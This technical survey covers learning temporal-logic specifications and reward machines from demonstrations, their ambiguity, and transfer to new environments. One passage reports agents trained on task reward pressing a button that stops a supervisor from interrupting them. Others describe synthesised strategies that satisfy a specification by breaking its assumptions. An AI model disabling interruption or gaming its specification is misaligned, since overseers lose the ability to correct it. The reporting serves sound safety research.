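*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies this combined problem. Their learner observes the environment's states, the labels and how the agent acts, but not the rewards or the machine's internal states, which they call "nodes". Their 2026 method, mentioned in the previous section, also does without the labels.

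An agent with a reward machine chooses its action according to the environment state s and the current node. The learner can't see the node, so it records the agent's behaviour as a prefix tree policy. This gives the probability of each action in state s after each feasible label sequence σ that can lead there:

π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, node reached after σ).

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if entropy-regularised agents using them have the same prefix tree policy. This relation includes both kinds of ambiguity. Machines for A and B are policy-equivalent in the corridor because they give the same rewards on every feasible sequence. Two machines with the same nodes and arrows can also be policy-equivalent while giving different rewards, if potential shaping turns one set of rewards into the other.

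The learner finds the nodes and arrows before it considers any rewards. It relies on the inference that two label sequences must lead to different nodes if the agent acts differently in the same state after each. In one test task, a robot patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D (these letters label rooms, not the corridor's formulas). After the sequence "A" it should head for room B, but after "A, B, A" it should head for room C. It is in room A both times, so the machine must be in different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example.

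They translate the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of constraints. For every pair of nodes i and j and every label k, a variable records whether k leads from i to j. The constraints are as follows:

1. Each label leads from each node to exactly one node.
2. The two sequences in each negative example end at different nodes.
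3. Optionally, repeating a label has no further effect. This suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent spends in a room.

The program starts with one node and adds another each time the constraints cannot be satisfied. Once it has a machine, it uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that explain the policy. Only this second stage uses the transition probabilities. The machine's nodes and arrows depend on which sequences are feasible and how the agent acts after them, so finding the machine is more like the formula column of the table, and finding the rewards is more like the reward column.

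### How long the sequences have to be

There are infinitely many label sequences, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a learner needs only those of length up to

|S| × u_max²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. With the policy known to this depth, the learned machine is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The proof runs the true machine, a candidate machine and the environment side by side, much like the product in the equivalence test. This product has at most |S| × u_max² states. Suppose the candidate wrongly sends two very long sequences to the same node, although the agent acts differently after them. Each sequence must visit some product state twice, and removing the steps between those visits doesn't change where either machine or the environment ends up. Repeating this shortens both sequences to within the bound, and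 they still conflict, so the candidate would already have violated a constraint from the shorter sequences.

In practice, sequences much shorter than the bound can be enough. The patrol grid has 16 cells and the true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256. At depth 6, the solver found exactly six machines. The starting node is fixed and the other three can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways, so all six are the true machine with its nodes renumbered.

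A learner could confirm this without knowing the true machine. That machine satisfies every constraint, so it is always among the solutions if the node limit is high enough. If all the solutions within that limit are policy-equivalent, the learner does not need longer sequences.

The floor plan affects the required depth. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the robot could no longer reach the machine's last node with the labels "A, B, C" and needed "A, hallway, B, hallway, C". They recovered the machine at depth 9, although this grid had only nine cells. Short sequences also keep the computation manageable. At depth 6, the original patrol task had 168,341 negative examples, which the rule about repeated labels reduced to 7,264.

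### Endings that look the same

One failure involves a simulated robot that rearranges three coloured blocks on three piles, with 60 possible arrangements. The robot has to make one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it makes the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing after that.

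Two of the true machine's four nodes are endings, one for success and one for failure. After either ending, nothing the robot does can change its future reward, so it moves blocks at random and its behaviour does not distinguish them. At depth 8, the learner found a three-node machine that merges the two endings. When Shehab and colleagues required four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted.

This ambiguity arises because the robot behaves the same way after either outcome, so the recordings don't show whether the machine is in the success node or the failure node. Unreachable traces aren't the cause, since the robot can reach both endings. Nor is demonstrator ambiguity, because an entropy-regularised robot will sometimes make the forbidden arrangement and be recorded doing so. A learner could tell the endings apart by asking a teacher about the two traces, or, if it also saw the rewards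 as Xu and colleagues' does, after one episode of each.

Potential shaping explains why the smaller machine can account for the behaviour. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Shaping can replace that stream with a single reward of 100 on arrival and nothing afterwards. Both endings then give no further reward, so the machine no longer needs to distinguish them and keeps no record of which one occurred. It can still give 100 for arriving at one and 0.2 for arriving at the other, which preserves the robot's preference between them.

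Shehab and colleagues suggest that a deeper policy would single out the four-node machine, but this seems to conflict with their method. The learner separates two nodes only when the agent acts differently after reaching them, and the robot always acts at random in both endings. The three-node machine therefore fits at every depth. The same machine with a spare fourth node that no sequence reaches also fits, and the arrows out of that node can point almost anywhere. Many of the machines that fit may differ only in such details.

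### Estimating the policy from recordings

The depth bound assumes that the learner knows the agent's action probabilities exactly. A learner that has only recordings must estimate them by counting what the agent did in each state after each label sequence. These estimates will differ by chance in small samples, so Shehab and colleagues accept a pair of sequences as a negative example only if the difference between their estimates is statistically convincing.

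This takes a lot of data. The block-stacking robot has nine possible actions. Suppose their observed probabilities after one sequence differ from those after another by a total of 1. At the 5% threshold used in these experiments, the learner needs about 80 visits to the same state after each sequence before it can count the pair, and long sequences rarely repeat that often.

The researchers tested this on the task with the forbidden arrangement and on a simpler one, where the robot makes three arrangements in order. In both cases the count can't fall below two, because the smallest correct machine has two equivalent numberings.

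| Recorded episodes | Machines that fit, three in order | Machines that fit, one forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not reported |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

A million episodes were enough for the first task but not the second. The wrong machine that remains for the second task ignores the forbidden arrangement if it occurs after the first required one. Recordings could rule this machine out by showing the robot back at the first arrangement after a failure, moving at random instead of with a purpose. But a robot moving at random seldom returns to a given arrangement by a given sequence, so such recordings are rare. The machine therefore remains because there is too little data, and more episodes could still rule it out.

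Mistaken negative examples cause a different problem. In one test, a simulated two-jointed arm had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in order, and the learner had a million recorded trajectories. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of its negative examples were wrong, depending on the threshold, and no machine satisfied them all. The researchers therefore switched to a solver that satisfies as many negative examples as possible while keeping the other constraints strict. It found two different machines, the same two that remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the wrong examples. The errors didn't affect the final result, but the recordings were not enough to distinguish the two machines.

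The last test used other researchers' recordings of thirsty mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. Given 200 trajectories of 22 steps each and a limit of two nodes, the learner found a single machine. The mouse seeks water in the first node and explores or heads home in the second. This agrees with earlier studies of the same mice.

The learned rewards explained much less than the nodes did. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, which an entropy-regularised agent would never produce, so Shehab and colleagues raised them to at least 0.05. The policy implied by the learned rewards was then at a distance of 2.66 from the estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for a policy of moving entirely at random. Allowing a third node gave a slightly worse fit, 2.71. The two-stage description is plausible, but it is "unique" only in that no other reward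 machine with at most two nodes fitted the selected examples, which doesn't mean that the mice behave like agents with a reward machine.

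## When is the ambiguity harmless?

Confusing two formulas does harm only if they disagree on an episode that occurs. Whether such an episode can occur depends on the environment where someone uses the learned formula and on what they use it for.

### The subset condition

Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent relative to an environment E, and a planner receives ψ when the user meant φ. This makes no difference in E. Every policy produces only feasible traces, and the formulas agree on all of those, so every policy satisfies φ exactly as often as it satisfies ψ. The best policies for ψ are therefore also the best for φ.

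The same holds in any environment E′ whose feasible traces are all feasible in E. If L(E′) ⊆ L(E), then

L(E′) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) ⊆ L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

so φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E′ as well. If someone puts a barrier in front of the wet floor in the corridor, A ("reach the desk") and B ("collect the parcel, then reach the desk") stay interchangeable, because the barrier only removes a trace.

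No weaker condition guarantees that every pair of formulas equivalent in E stays equivalent in E′. Suppose E′ allows even one finite trace t that E does not. A formula that describes t exactly, label by label, is equivalent to "false" in E but not in E′. A particular pair may still be equivalent in E′, which the equivalence test can establish by searching E′.

A smaller building can fail the condition. If the robot starts in the hall instead of in S, it has fewer cells to visit, but the sequence "nothing, d, d, d, …" becomes feasible and separates A from B.

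When outcomes are random, removing one of them can break the equivalence between two specifications. In the slippery corridor, A is equivalent to "true" because a robot on the wet floor eventually leaves it with probability one. Staying there forever is a possible trace, but it has probability zero. If leaving becomes impossible, a robot that steps onto the wet floor is certain to stay there, which satisfies "true" and violates A. Removing some of the robot's actions never breaks the equivalence, because every remaining policy was already available.

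### Traces that no building allows

The meaning of the labels rules out some traces in every correctly labelled environment. Let M be the set of traces consistent with what the labels mean. Every correctly labelled environment E has L(E) ⊆ M, so two formulas that agree on M agree in every such environment. For example, "eventually in the lab" and "eventually in the lab and not in the kitchen" differ only on traces where the robot enters the lab and is also in the kitchen whenever it is in the lab. If the rooms don't overlap and the sensors work, no building produces such a trace.

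Two specifications that always agree in one environment can still differ in meaning. In this report's first example trace, the robot's charger is in the lab, so "charger" always comes with "lab", but someone could move the charger. In Taxi, "deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" seem equivalent, but they would differ if the cab started with a passenger aboard, because it could then deliver without an earlier pickup.

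### No guarantee for demonstrator ambiguity

A and C ("reach the desk and never touch the wet floor") differ on a feasible trace, so confusing them can do harm even in the corridor where the demonstrations took place. Suppose a planner receives A and no information about the cost of moves. Every policy reaches the desk, so every policy satisfies A with probability 1. A policy that crosses the wet floor with probability q satisfies C with probability 1 − q, but the planner has no reason to prefer q = 0 to q = 1. The demonstrators avoided the water to save a move, and this planner has no reason to save moves. Adding the same move cost makes it take the direct route again, but only while that route is shorter.

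The opposite mistake is harmless here. A planner that receives C when the user meant A takes the direct route, which satisfies both. More generally, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proves that if one formula implies another and some policy satisfies the stronger one with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both. If no policy does, a planner optimizing for the stronger formula may needlessly violate the weaker one too.

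When several policies are equally good, small details of training can decide which one a learner returns. Bacchiani trained agents to cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. If an agent stepped on a certain square, it also had to visit a "reset" square later. Two eight-move routes satisfy this specification, one by triggering the rule and then resetting, the other by never triggering it. The study measured the share of successful episodes in which the reset rule made no difference. Compared with similarly successful policies, this share was 0.24 higher on average when agents were rewarded only at the end, and 0.17 lower when they also received shaping rewards along the way, which do not change the optimal policies.

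Sometimes doing what the missing clause forbids helps the planner satisfy the rest of the specification. In another of Bacchiani's tests, the specification was to reach a goal without pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent. A policy that doesn't press the button can reach the goal in at most half of the episodes. Agents trained only on the task's own reward pressed it in 47 of 50 runs. Agents rewarded for satisfying the full specification never pressed it in 50 runs under each of two reward schemes. If a learner reduced this specification to "reach the goal" because every demonstrator had left the button alone, a planner using the result could reach the goal more often by pressing it.

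### Copying, monitoring and optimising

People use a learned specification in at least three ways. They may copy the demonstrated behaviour, monitor someone else's behaviour, or search for a policy that satisfies the formula as often as possible. These uses involve different traces.

| Use in the original environment | Traces involved | Dynamics ambiguity | Demonstrator ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
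| Copying | Those the demonstrators produce | Harmless | Harmless if the copy is faithful |
| Monitoring | Those the monitored agent produces | Harmless | Depends on the agent |
| Optimising | Potentially any feasible trace | Harmless | Can do harm |

Skalse and Abate make a related distinction for rewards. Someone who wants to understand an agent needs its true preferences, but someone who only wants to imitate it can use any inferred preferences that help with the imitation.

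Lazzati and Metelli (2025) quantify this dependence on the application in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They describe an application by a set of possible choices and a loss for each choice under each reward. For imitation, the loss is the gap between the expected rewards of the original policy and the copy. For planning, it is the gap between the best policy and the chosen one, possibly in an environment with different dynamics. Since the true reward is unknown, they take the largest loss over all rewards that fit the data. The same calculation works for formulas. If A and C both fit, copying the direct runs has a loss of 0 under either. A policy that crosses the wet floor with probability q has a loss of 0 under A and q under C, so its worst-case loss is q.

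A monitor's mistakes depend on the agent it monitors. If the user meant C, a monitor that checks A makes no mistakes about a robot that always takes the direct route. If the robot instead chooses its route by tossing a coin, the monitor wrongly approves half of the deliveries.

Monitors often have to report before an episode ends, and they can reach verdicts on equivalent formulas at different times. An ordinary monitor can confirm "True" at the start, but it can confirm A only when the robot reaches the desk. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) studies monitors that consider only the continuations allowed by an assumption about the system. In one example, the property requires an event a within 10 time units and no event b within 20. Without an assumption, the monitor must wait until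 time 20 to confirm this. If it may assume that b never occurs in the first time unit or within ten units after an a, it can sometimes confirm the property at time 10.

The difference in timing disappears if the monitor uses the environment as its assumption. Its verdict then depends only on which feasible traces the formula accepts, and equivalent formulas accept the same ones. A monitor with a map of the corridor can confirm both A and B as soon as the robot starts.

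### A bound on the loss

Ambiguity between φ and ψ can be almost harmless if the traces that satisfy only one of them are possible but rare under every policy. Let Δ be the largest probability that any policy gives to this set of traces, the symmetric difference L(φ) △ L(ψ). For any one policy, the probabilities of satisfying φ and ψ differ by at most Δ, because all other traces satisfy both or neither.

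Now let π be a best policy for φ, which the user meant, and σ a best policy for ψ, which the planner received. Then

P^σ(φ) ≥ P^σ(ψ) − Δ ≥ P^π(ψ) − Δ ≥ P^π(φ) − 2Δ.

The first and last steps swap one formula for the other while keeping the policy fixed. The middle step holds because σ is at least as good as π for ψ. Planning for the wrong formula therefore lowers the probability of satisfying the right one by at most 2Δ.

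Suppose the corridor gets a side door that leads from S straight to the desk and is open in 10% of episodes. The user meant B, but the planner received A. If the planner favors short routes, the robot will use the door whenever it is open and arrive without the parcel. It will satisfy B in 90% of episodes, while a robot that always goes past the shelf satisfies B every time, so the loss is 0.1. No policy can produce the trace "nothing, d, d, d, …" in more than 10% of episodes, so Δ = 0.1 and the bound is 0.2.

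The bound is twice the loss here because B implies A. The proof gives a tighter bound, which is the probability that π satisfies φ but not ψ plus the probability that σ satisfies ψ but not φ. If one formula implies the other, one of these terms is zero, so the loss is at most Δ.

When neither formula implies the other, the loss can reach 2Δ. Suppose one route satisfies both formulas in 80% of episodes and only φ in another 10%, while a second route satisfies both in 70% and only ψ in another 10%. Both routes satisfy ψ in 80% of episodes, so a planner given ψ may take the second. It then satisfies φ in 70% of episodes instead of 90%, a loss of 0.2, while Δ is again 0.1.

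Δ is a maximum over all policies, so random testing may badly underestimate it, just as it missed most of the wrong formulas in Roy and Huang's environments. The bound also gives every episode the same weight, however serious the error, though an error in 1% of deliveries may be acceptable for office post but not for medicine.

### Satisfying a formula by breaking its assumptions

In the original environment it doesn't matter which member of an equivalence class a planner receives, but elsewhere it can matter a great deal. If ε describes the original environment, the weakest member of φ's class is ε → φ. Any trace that violates ε satisfies this formula, so for every policy π

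P^π(ε → φ) = P^π(¬ε) + P^π(ε ∧ φ).

A policy that is certain to break ε gets a perfect score, whatever it does about φ.

In the corridor, ε includes the condition that the robot reaches the shelf on its first move. Suppose that in a new building the robot can also wait in S, and the direct way from the hall to the desk is blocked, so the only route to the desk crosses the wet floor. C is now impossible to satisfy, but the planner can still satisfy ε → C by waiting in S for one step. The trace then begins "nothing, nothing", which makes ε false, so the robot may cross the wet floor or never deliver anything.

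This problem is well known in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems that must meet a specification whatever their surroundings do. Researchers often write the specification as "assumptions imply guarantees". In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a specification to a football coach's promise to win provided that no player gets injured, which the coach can keep by injuring a player.

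Their formal example is a system that must grant each request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, its users must either repeat a request too early or stop asking. Either breaks the assumption, so the system satisfies its specification without granting any requests.

A system can also exploit the failure of an assumption when it did not cause that failure. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight controller built to handle fewer than 100 planes at a time. If too many arrive, the assumption is false, so the implication is true whatever the controller does, and it may stop serving any of them.

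Synthesis tools can produce strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumption fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The specification requires the first robot to keep visiting two opposite corners, assuming that the second keeps visiting the other two. A sensible strategy has them take turns in the narrow middle. The tool slugs instead produced a strategy that moves the first robot into one of the second robot's corners and leaves it there forever. The second robot can then no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the specification holds.

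### Replies from reactive synthesis

One reply is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts an assumption only if the environment can make it true whatever the agent does. This rules out "the agent eventually performs this action", since the agent may never perform it. For the assumptions it accepts, the paper proves that any strategy satisfying the implication also achieves the goal in every environment that enforces the assumption. When the robot makes every choice, as in the deterministic corridor, requiring the building to enforce ε is the subset condition again, because the building enforces ε exactly when all its feasible traces satisfy ε, which means L(E′) ⊆ L(E).

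The restriction would exclude the maze, because the first robot can always block the second. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar requirement from earlier work as "rather strong". Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and instead require a strategy in which the first robot always leaves the second some way to continue its rounds. Their algorithm enforces this with the same asymptotic complexity as the usual method, and in the maze it produces the strategy of taking turns.

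No LTL formula can express their requirement. If the second robot never reaches its corner, the trace may be the same whether the first robot blocked it or the second chose to stay away. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what else could have happened, but an LTL formula is evaluated only on what did happen. A better LTL formula from the same class therefore can't replace the restriction on strategies. Majumdar and colleagues note that the requirement can be written in CTL*, a branching-time logic whose formulas can also refer to what could have happened.

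*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) adds the requirement that an assumption should not exclude any trace on which the system achieves its goal. The corridor's ε fails this requirement. It excludes almost every successful delivery in any other building, only because the cells come in a different order.

An agent that decides when an episode ends can also break an assumption by stopping before the assumption comes true. A robot that could switch itself off in S would satisfy ε → C at once, because its trace would be the single label "nothing" and it would never reach the shelf. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* avoids this by evaluating the goal on the finite trace the agent chose, but the assumption on the whole infinite trace.

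Bloem and colleagues want a system to meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they fail, keep trying when success isn't guaranteed, and help its environment meet the assumptions. None of the 11 approaches they compared met all four goals, and the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees met only the first.

### When the formula forbids everything

The strongest member of the class, ε ∧ φ, instead rejects every trace that was infeasible in the original environment, including acceptable ones. Suppose a new building has one extra unlabelled cell between the shelf and the hall. Every delivery now takes one step longer, so no trace in this building satisfies ε, and ε ∧ C forbids everything the robot can do.

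A formula that rejects everything gives a planner no guidance. Every policy satisfies ε ∧ C with probability zero, so one that crosses the wet floor scores as well as any other. A synthesis tool would normally report that the task is unrealisable and return no strategy.

Some researchers want robots to make their best attempt in such cases. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) and *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) build on admissible strategies, which exist even when no strategy guarantees success. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy succeeds in every case where it does and in at least one more. Suppose someone else controls a door between the hall and the desk and may keep it shut. No strategy guarantees C, but waiting at the door succeeds whenever that person opens it, while crossing the wet floor never does. If no feasible trace satisfies the formula, every strategy is admissible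 because none ever succeeds, so admissibility doesn't help the robot choose.

A monitor can avoid both extremes by reporting that its assumption has failed. Cimatti and colleagues give their monitors four verdicts: satisfied, violated, unknown and "out-of-model". The last means that the observations are impossible under the assumption. The table compares this with three formulas that are equivalent in the original corridor.

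| Complete trace | B | Strongest, ε ∧ B | Weakest, ε → B | Monitor for B that assumes ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, p, nothing, d (original route) | accepts | accepts | accepts | satisfied |
| nothing, d (side door) | rejects | rejects | accepts | out-of-model |
| nothing, p, nothing, nothing, d (extra cell) | accepts | rejects | accepts | out-of-model |

The verdict "out-of-model" does not distinguish the failed delivery in the second row from the successful one in the third. Cimatti and colleagues note the same effect in their timed example, where a late b can break the assumption even though the property holds. They treat the verdict as a sign that the assumption needs refining. For the building with the side door, refining the assumption means adding the door to the map, after which A and B are no longer equivalent.

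## What happens when the environment changes?

A change to the building can cause trouble in two ways. It may let the robot produce new traces, some of which satisfy one formula but not another that was equivalent to it in the old building. It may also make the easiest route one that the demonstrators had no reason to take.

### Changes that make new traces feasible

The traces an environment allows depend on its moves, starting states and labels, and on what other people can do and what can happen by chance. The table gives an example of each kind of change in the corridor. In every row, the two specifications agree on all complete traces of the original corridor, but the new trace satisfies only one.

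| Change | Example | A new trace | Specifications it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New move | A side door leads from S to the desk | nothing, d | A and B |
| New starting state | The robot starts on the wet floor | w, d | C and "reach the desk and stay dry after the first moment" |
| Stronger actuators | New wheels let the robot drive from the desk back onto the wet floor | nothing, p, nothing, d, w | C and "stay dry until the desk" (¬w U d) |
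| Other agents | Someone can lock the room with the desk | nothing, p, nothing, nothing, … | A and "true" |
| Disturbance | Someone sets off an alarm | nothing, p, alarm, d | "halt after an alarm" and "never halt after an alarm" |
| Different sensor | p now comes from the gripper, and the shelf is empty | nothing, nothing, nothing, d | A and B |

In the last row, the robot drives exactly as it did before. Feasible traces are sequences of labels, so a new sensor can change them even if the building stays the same.

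The side door separates A ("reach the desk") from B ("collect the parcel, then reach the desk"). A planner that has A and favours short routes will go through the door when it is open and arrive without the parcel. If the door is always open and the user meant B, every delivery fails, although the same formula never caused a failure before the door existed. If the planner has B and the user meant A, it only wastes two moves by going past the shelf.

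### When a different route becomes the shortest

Now suppose there is no side door, but builders add two unlabelled cells to the passage from the hall to the desk, making it three moves long. A dry delivery then takes five moves, and one across the wet floor still takes four. A hurried planner that has A crosses the wet floor, while a planner that has C ("reach the desk and never touch the wet floor") takes the dry route.

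The wet crossing was always feasible, so this change exposes demonstrator ambiguity. In the earlier model with β = 3, a demonstrator whose task is A crosses the wet floor in 4.7% of deliveries in the original corridor and 95.3% in the longer one. The recordings from the original corridor hardly distinguish A from C, but the two formulas now lead to opposite routes. Because the routes differ, a building with the longer corridor would have been a good place to collect demonstrations.

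The longer passage also causes dynamics ambiguity, because the long dry trace is new. In the original corridor, "reach the desk within four moves" is equivalent to A, since both routes meet the deadline. In the longer corridor, only the wet crossing meets it. A planner given the deadline formula will therefore cross the wet floor, even if nothing else favors a faster route.

### Repeating the equivalence test before deployment

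The product search that Roy and Huang use during learning can also run on a map of the new building before the robot goes there. It needs:

- every state and every possible move, including moves that other people or chance can cause
- all possible starting states, and the points where an episode may end
- the label of each state, as the deployed robot's own sensors will report it
- the rival formulas that fitted the original data

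With the side door on the map, the search takes two labels. The branch through the shelf closes as before, but the move through the door satisfies A but not B, so the trace "nothing, d" distinguishes A from B.

Roy and Huang's learner deletes a formula as soon as the formula turns out to be equivalent to the current hypothesis in the training environment, which happened about 300 times per run. The deleted formulas can include the one the teacher meant. Anyone who wants to repeat the equivalence test in another environment has to save these formulas or generate them again.

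A map without the side door would make some formulas look equivalent when they are not. If nobody knows whether a door will be open, it is safer to draw it as open. Finite traces that are feasible with the door shut are also feasible with it open, so by the subset condition, formulas that are equivalent with the door open are also equivalent with it shut.

The search must also run to the end. Roy and Huang's implementation stops a comparison that is still undecided after 30 actions and skips that rival. This did not affect their final hypotheses, but an undecided comparison should count as a warning before deployment.

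The planner chooses a different route in the longer corridor, but the test gives no new warning about A and C. It distinguishes them in both corridors, with the same wet crossing as its example. To catch the change, an engineer can compute the plan for A in the new building and check its trace against every formula that fitted the recordings. The plan crosses the wet floor, so its trace violates C. This check requires the cost of each move as well as the map, and its result applies only to the planner that the engineer used.

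### Are temporal specifications independent of the environment?

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that temporal formulas can state tasks independently of the environment, while reward functions often cannot. In their main example, an agent has to reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action takes the agent through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other normally takes it safely to the goal, but with probability p traps it in a bad state forever.

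The first action never accomplishes the task and the second accomplishes it with probability 1 − p, so the second is better whenever p is below 1. The formula ¬b U g ("avoid bad states until the goal") ranks the two actions correctly for every such p.

Suppose a reward replaces the formula, giving 1 for the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Any r above 0.16 makes the second action better when p = 0.1, but no value of r does when p = 0.3. The total penalty for staying in a bad state forever is r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, compared with r for passing through once. Once p reaches 0.2, the second action's expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the first's, whatever the value of r. If the floor became that slippery, an engineer who had tuned the penalty at p = 0.1 could repair the reward only by making it depend on whether the agent has already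 been in a bad state.

A formula means the same thing in every environment, but the best policy for it can change abruptly. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions. If the first action never leaves the good state and the second leaves it with probability 0.001 at each step, always choosing the first satisfies the formula with probability 1, while always choosing the second satisfies it with probability 0. An agent cannot reliably distinguish such actions with any finite number of trials.

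Their solution, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), gives each temporal operator a fixed chance of expiring at each step. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring, the second action succeeds with a probability of about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or 0.99. A small error in the estimated probabilities then makes only a small difference.

Expiring operators also make planners favor shorter routes. In the longer corridor, suppose "eventually" in A has a 10% chance of expiring at each step. Crossing the wet floor satisfies A with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, while the dry route does so with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the planner crosses the wet floor. Under the same rule, the dry route also satisfies ¬w U d with probability 0.59, but the wet route never does, because this formula mentions the wet floor. The planner therefore takes the dry route however long the passage becomes.

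The claim of independence is convincing for formulas like this one, where a person has written down what matters. Littman and colleagues make it only for written formulas and leave inferring specifications from behaviour to future work. They write the taxi task as F(p ∧ F q), "pick up the passenger, then deliver". Given the same task in the Taxi environment, Roy and Huang's learner returns a formula equivalent to "deliver". That formula means the same thing in every environment, but outside Taxi it may not be what the user wanted. Abate and colleagues found the opposite problem, "environmental bias", in which a learned automaton requires steps that were necessary only because of the floor plan.

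People can make the same mistake when they write formulas. Someone who has worked only in the corridor might write F d when they want a parcel, because every robot they have seen reach the desk was carrying one. Written formulas also depend on the labels keeping their meaning, as the gripper sensor in the first table shows. But a writer can mention the parcel even in an environment where doing so makes no difference, whereas demonstrations from that environment give a learner no evidence for or against mentioning it.

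### Rewards under different dynamics

Rewards can fail after smaller changes than formulas can. In their analysis of inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities, τ₁, will produce the right behaviour under another, τ₂. Their negative answer rests on a lemma with precise conditions. For any true reward R₁ and any target values r(s, a), there is a reward R₂ such that

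- under τ₁, every action in every state has the same average reward under R₂ as under R₁
- under τ₂, the average reward of action a in state s under R₂ is r(s, a), wherever τ₁(s, a) ≠ τ₂(s, a).

The reward must be able to depend on the next state, and the training data must depend only on average rewards. The second condition holds for optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational agents, the three standard models. The values can be chosen freely only for state–action pairs whose transition probabilities differ. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proves the lemma by treating the old and new probabilities as vectors. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations for R₂ always have a solution.

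For example, in training the robot leaves the slippery wet floor with probability 1/2 at each step, and the average reward there is 2. Let x be the reward for leaving and y for staying, so x + y = 4. Suppose we want the average to be −100 after the floor changes.

| New chance of leaving | Reward for leaving, x | Reward for staying, y | Average in training | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
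| 0.25 | 206 | −202 | 2 | −100 |
| 0.49 | 5,102 | −5,098 | 2 | −100 |

Even a change from 0.50 to 0.49 is enough, but only if the rewards are enormous. If we know the rewards lie between −10 and 10, the average after that change must be between 1.84 and 2.16. Skalse and Abate's strongest version of the result measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores their overall size. Rewards that fit the training data can be at a distance of 1 from each other after any change in the dynamics, however small. They prove a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

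They also illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid. In training, the action "right" moves it right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 3 and 1 for the diagonal moves, which also averages 1. The robot behaves the same way in training under both rewards. If it stops slipping, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

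### Separating rewards from dynamics

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) examines a related failure that occurs even when the reward depends only on the state and action. Potential shaping depends on where each action leads in the training environment. If an action later leads somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

In the corridor with a reward of 8 for entering the desk and γ = 0.5, we can shape the reward with a potential of 2 in the hall, 12 on the wet floor and 0 at the desk. Going straight from the hall to the desk then earns 8 − 2 = 6. Turning left onto the wet floor earns 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4, and moving from there to the desk earns 8 − 12 = −4, so the wet route is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2. The robot goes straight to the desk, as it would under the original reward.

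Now someone puts up a barrier, so that turning left leaves the robot in the hall. The robot collects 4 for every bump, so bumping forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. Delivering is worth only 6, so the robot stays in the hall and keeps bumping into the barrier. A and B are still equivalent in this building, because the robot has to pass the shelf before reaching the barrier or the desk.

Fu and colleagues address this by learning a reward that depends only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward has this form and the dynamics meet a technical condition, a state-only reward that gives the right behaviour in training also gives it under any other dynamics. Their algorithm learns such a reward alongside a separate shaping term, which it discards before transfer. Skalse and Abate likewise note that restricting the possible rewards can avoid some of their negative results if the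 true reward satisfies the restriction.

This remedy would not separate A from B. Even if the state includes whether the robot is carrying the parcel, A and B differ only in the reward for being at the desk without it, and the robot never reaches that state in the original corridor. The theorem assumes that the learned reward gives the right behaviour in every state, but the recordings contain no evidence about behaviour in this one.

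### How far a reward can travel

If rewards are bounded, a small change in the dynamics should do only limited harm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for demonstrators who take every action with nonzero probability, as entropy-regularised agents do. In their setting, rewards depend on the state and action, so shaping is the only remaining ambiguity. They measure the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of shaping terms that behaviour in each environment leaves undetermined.

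For a reward learned in one environment, the loss in another is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max).

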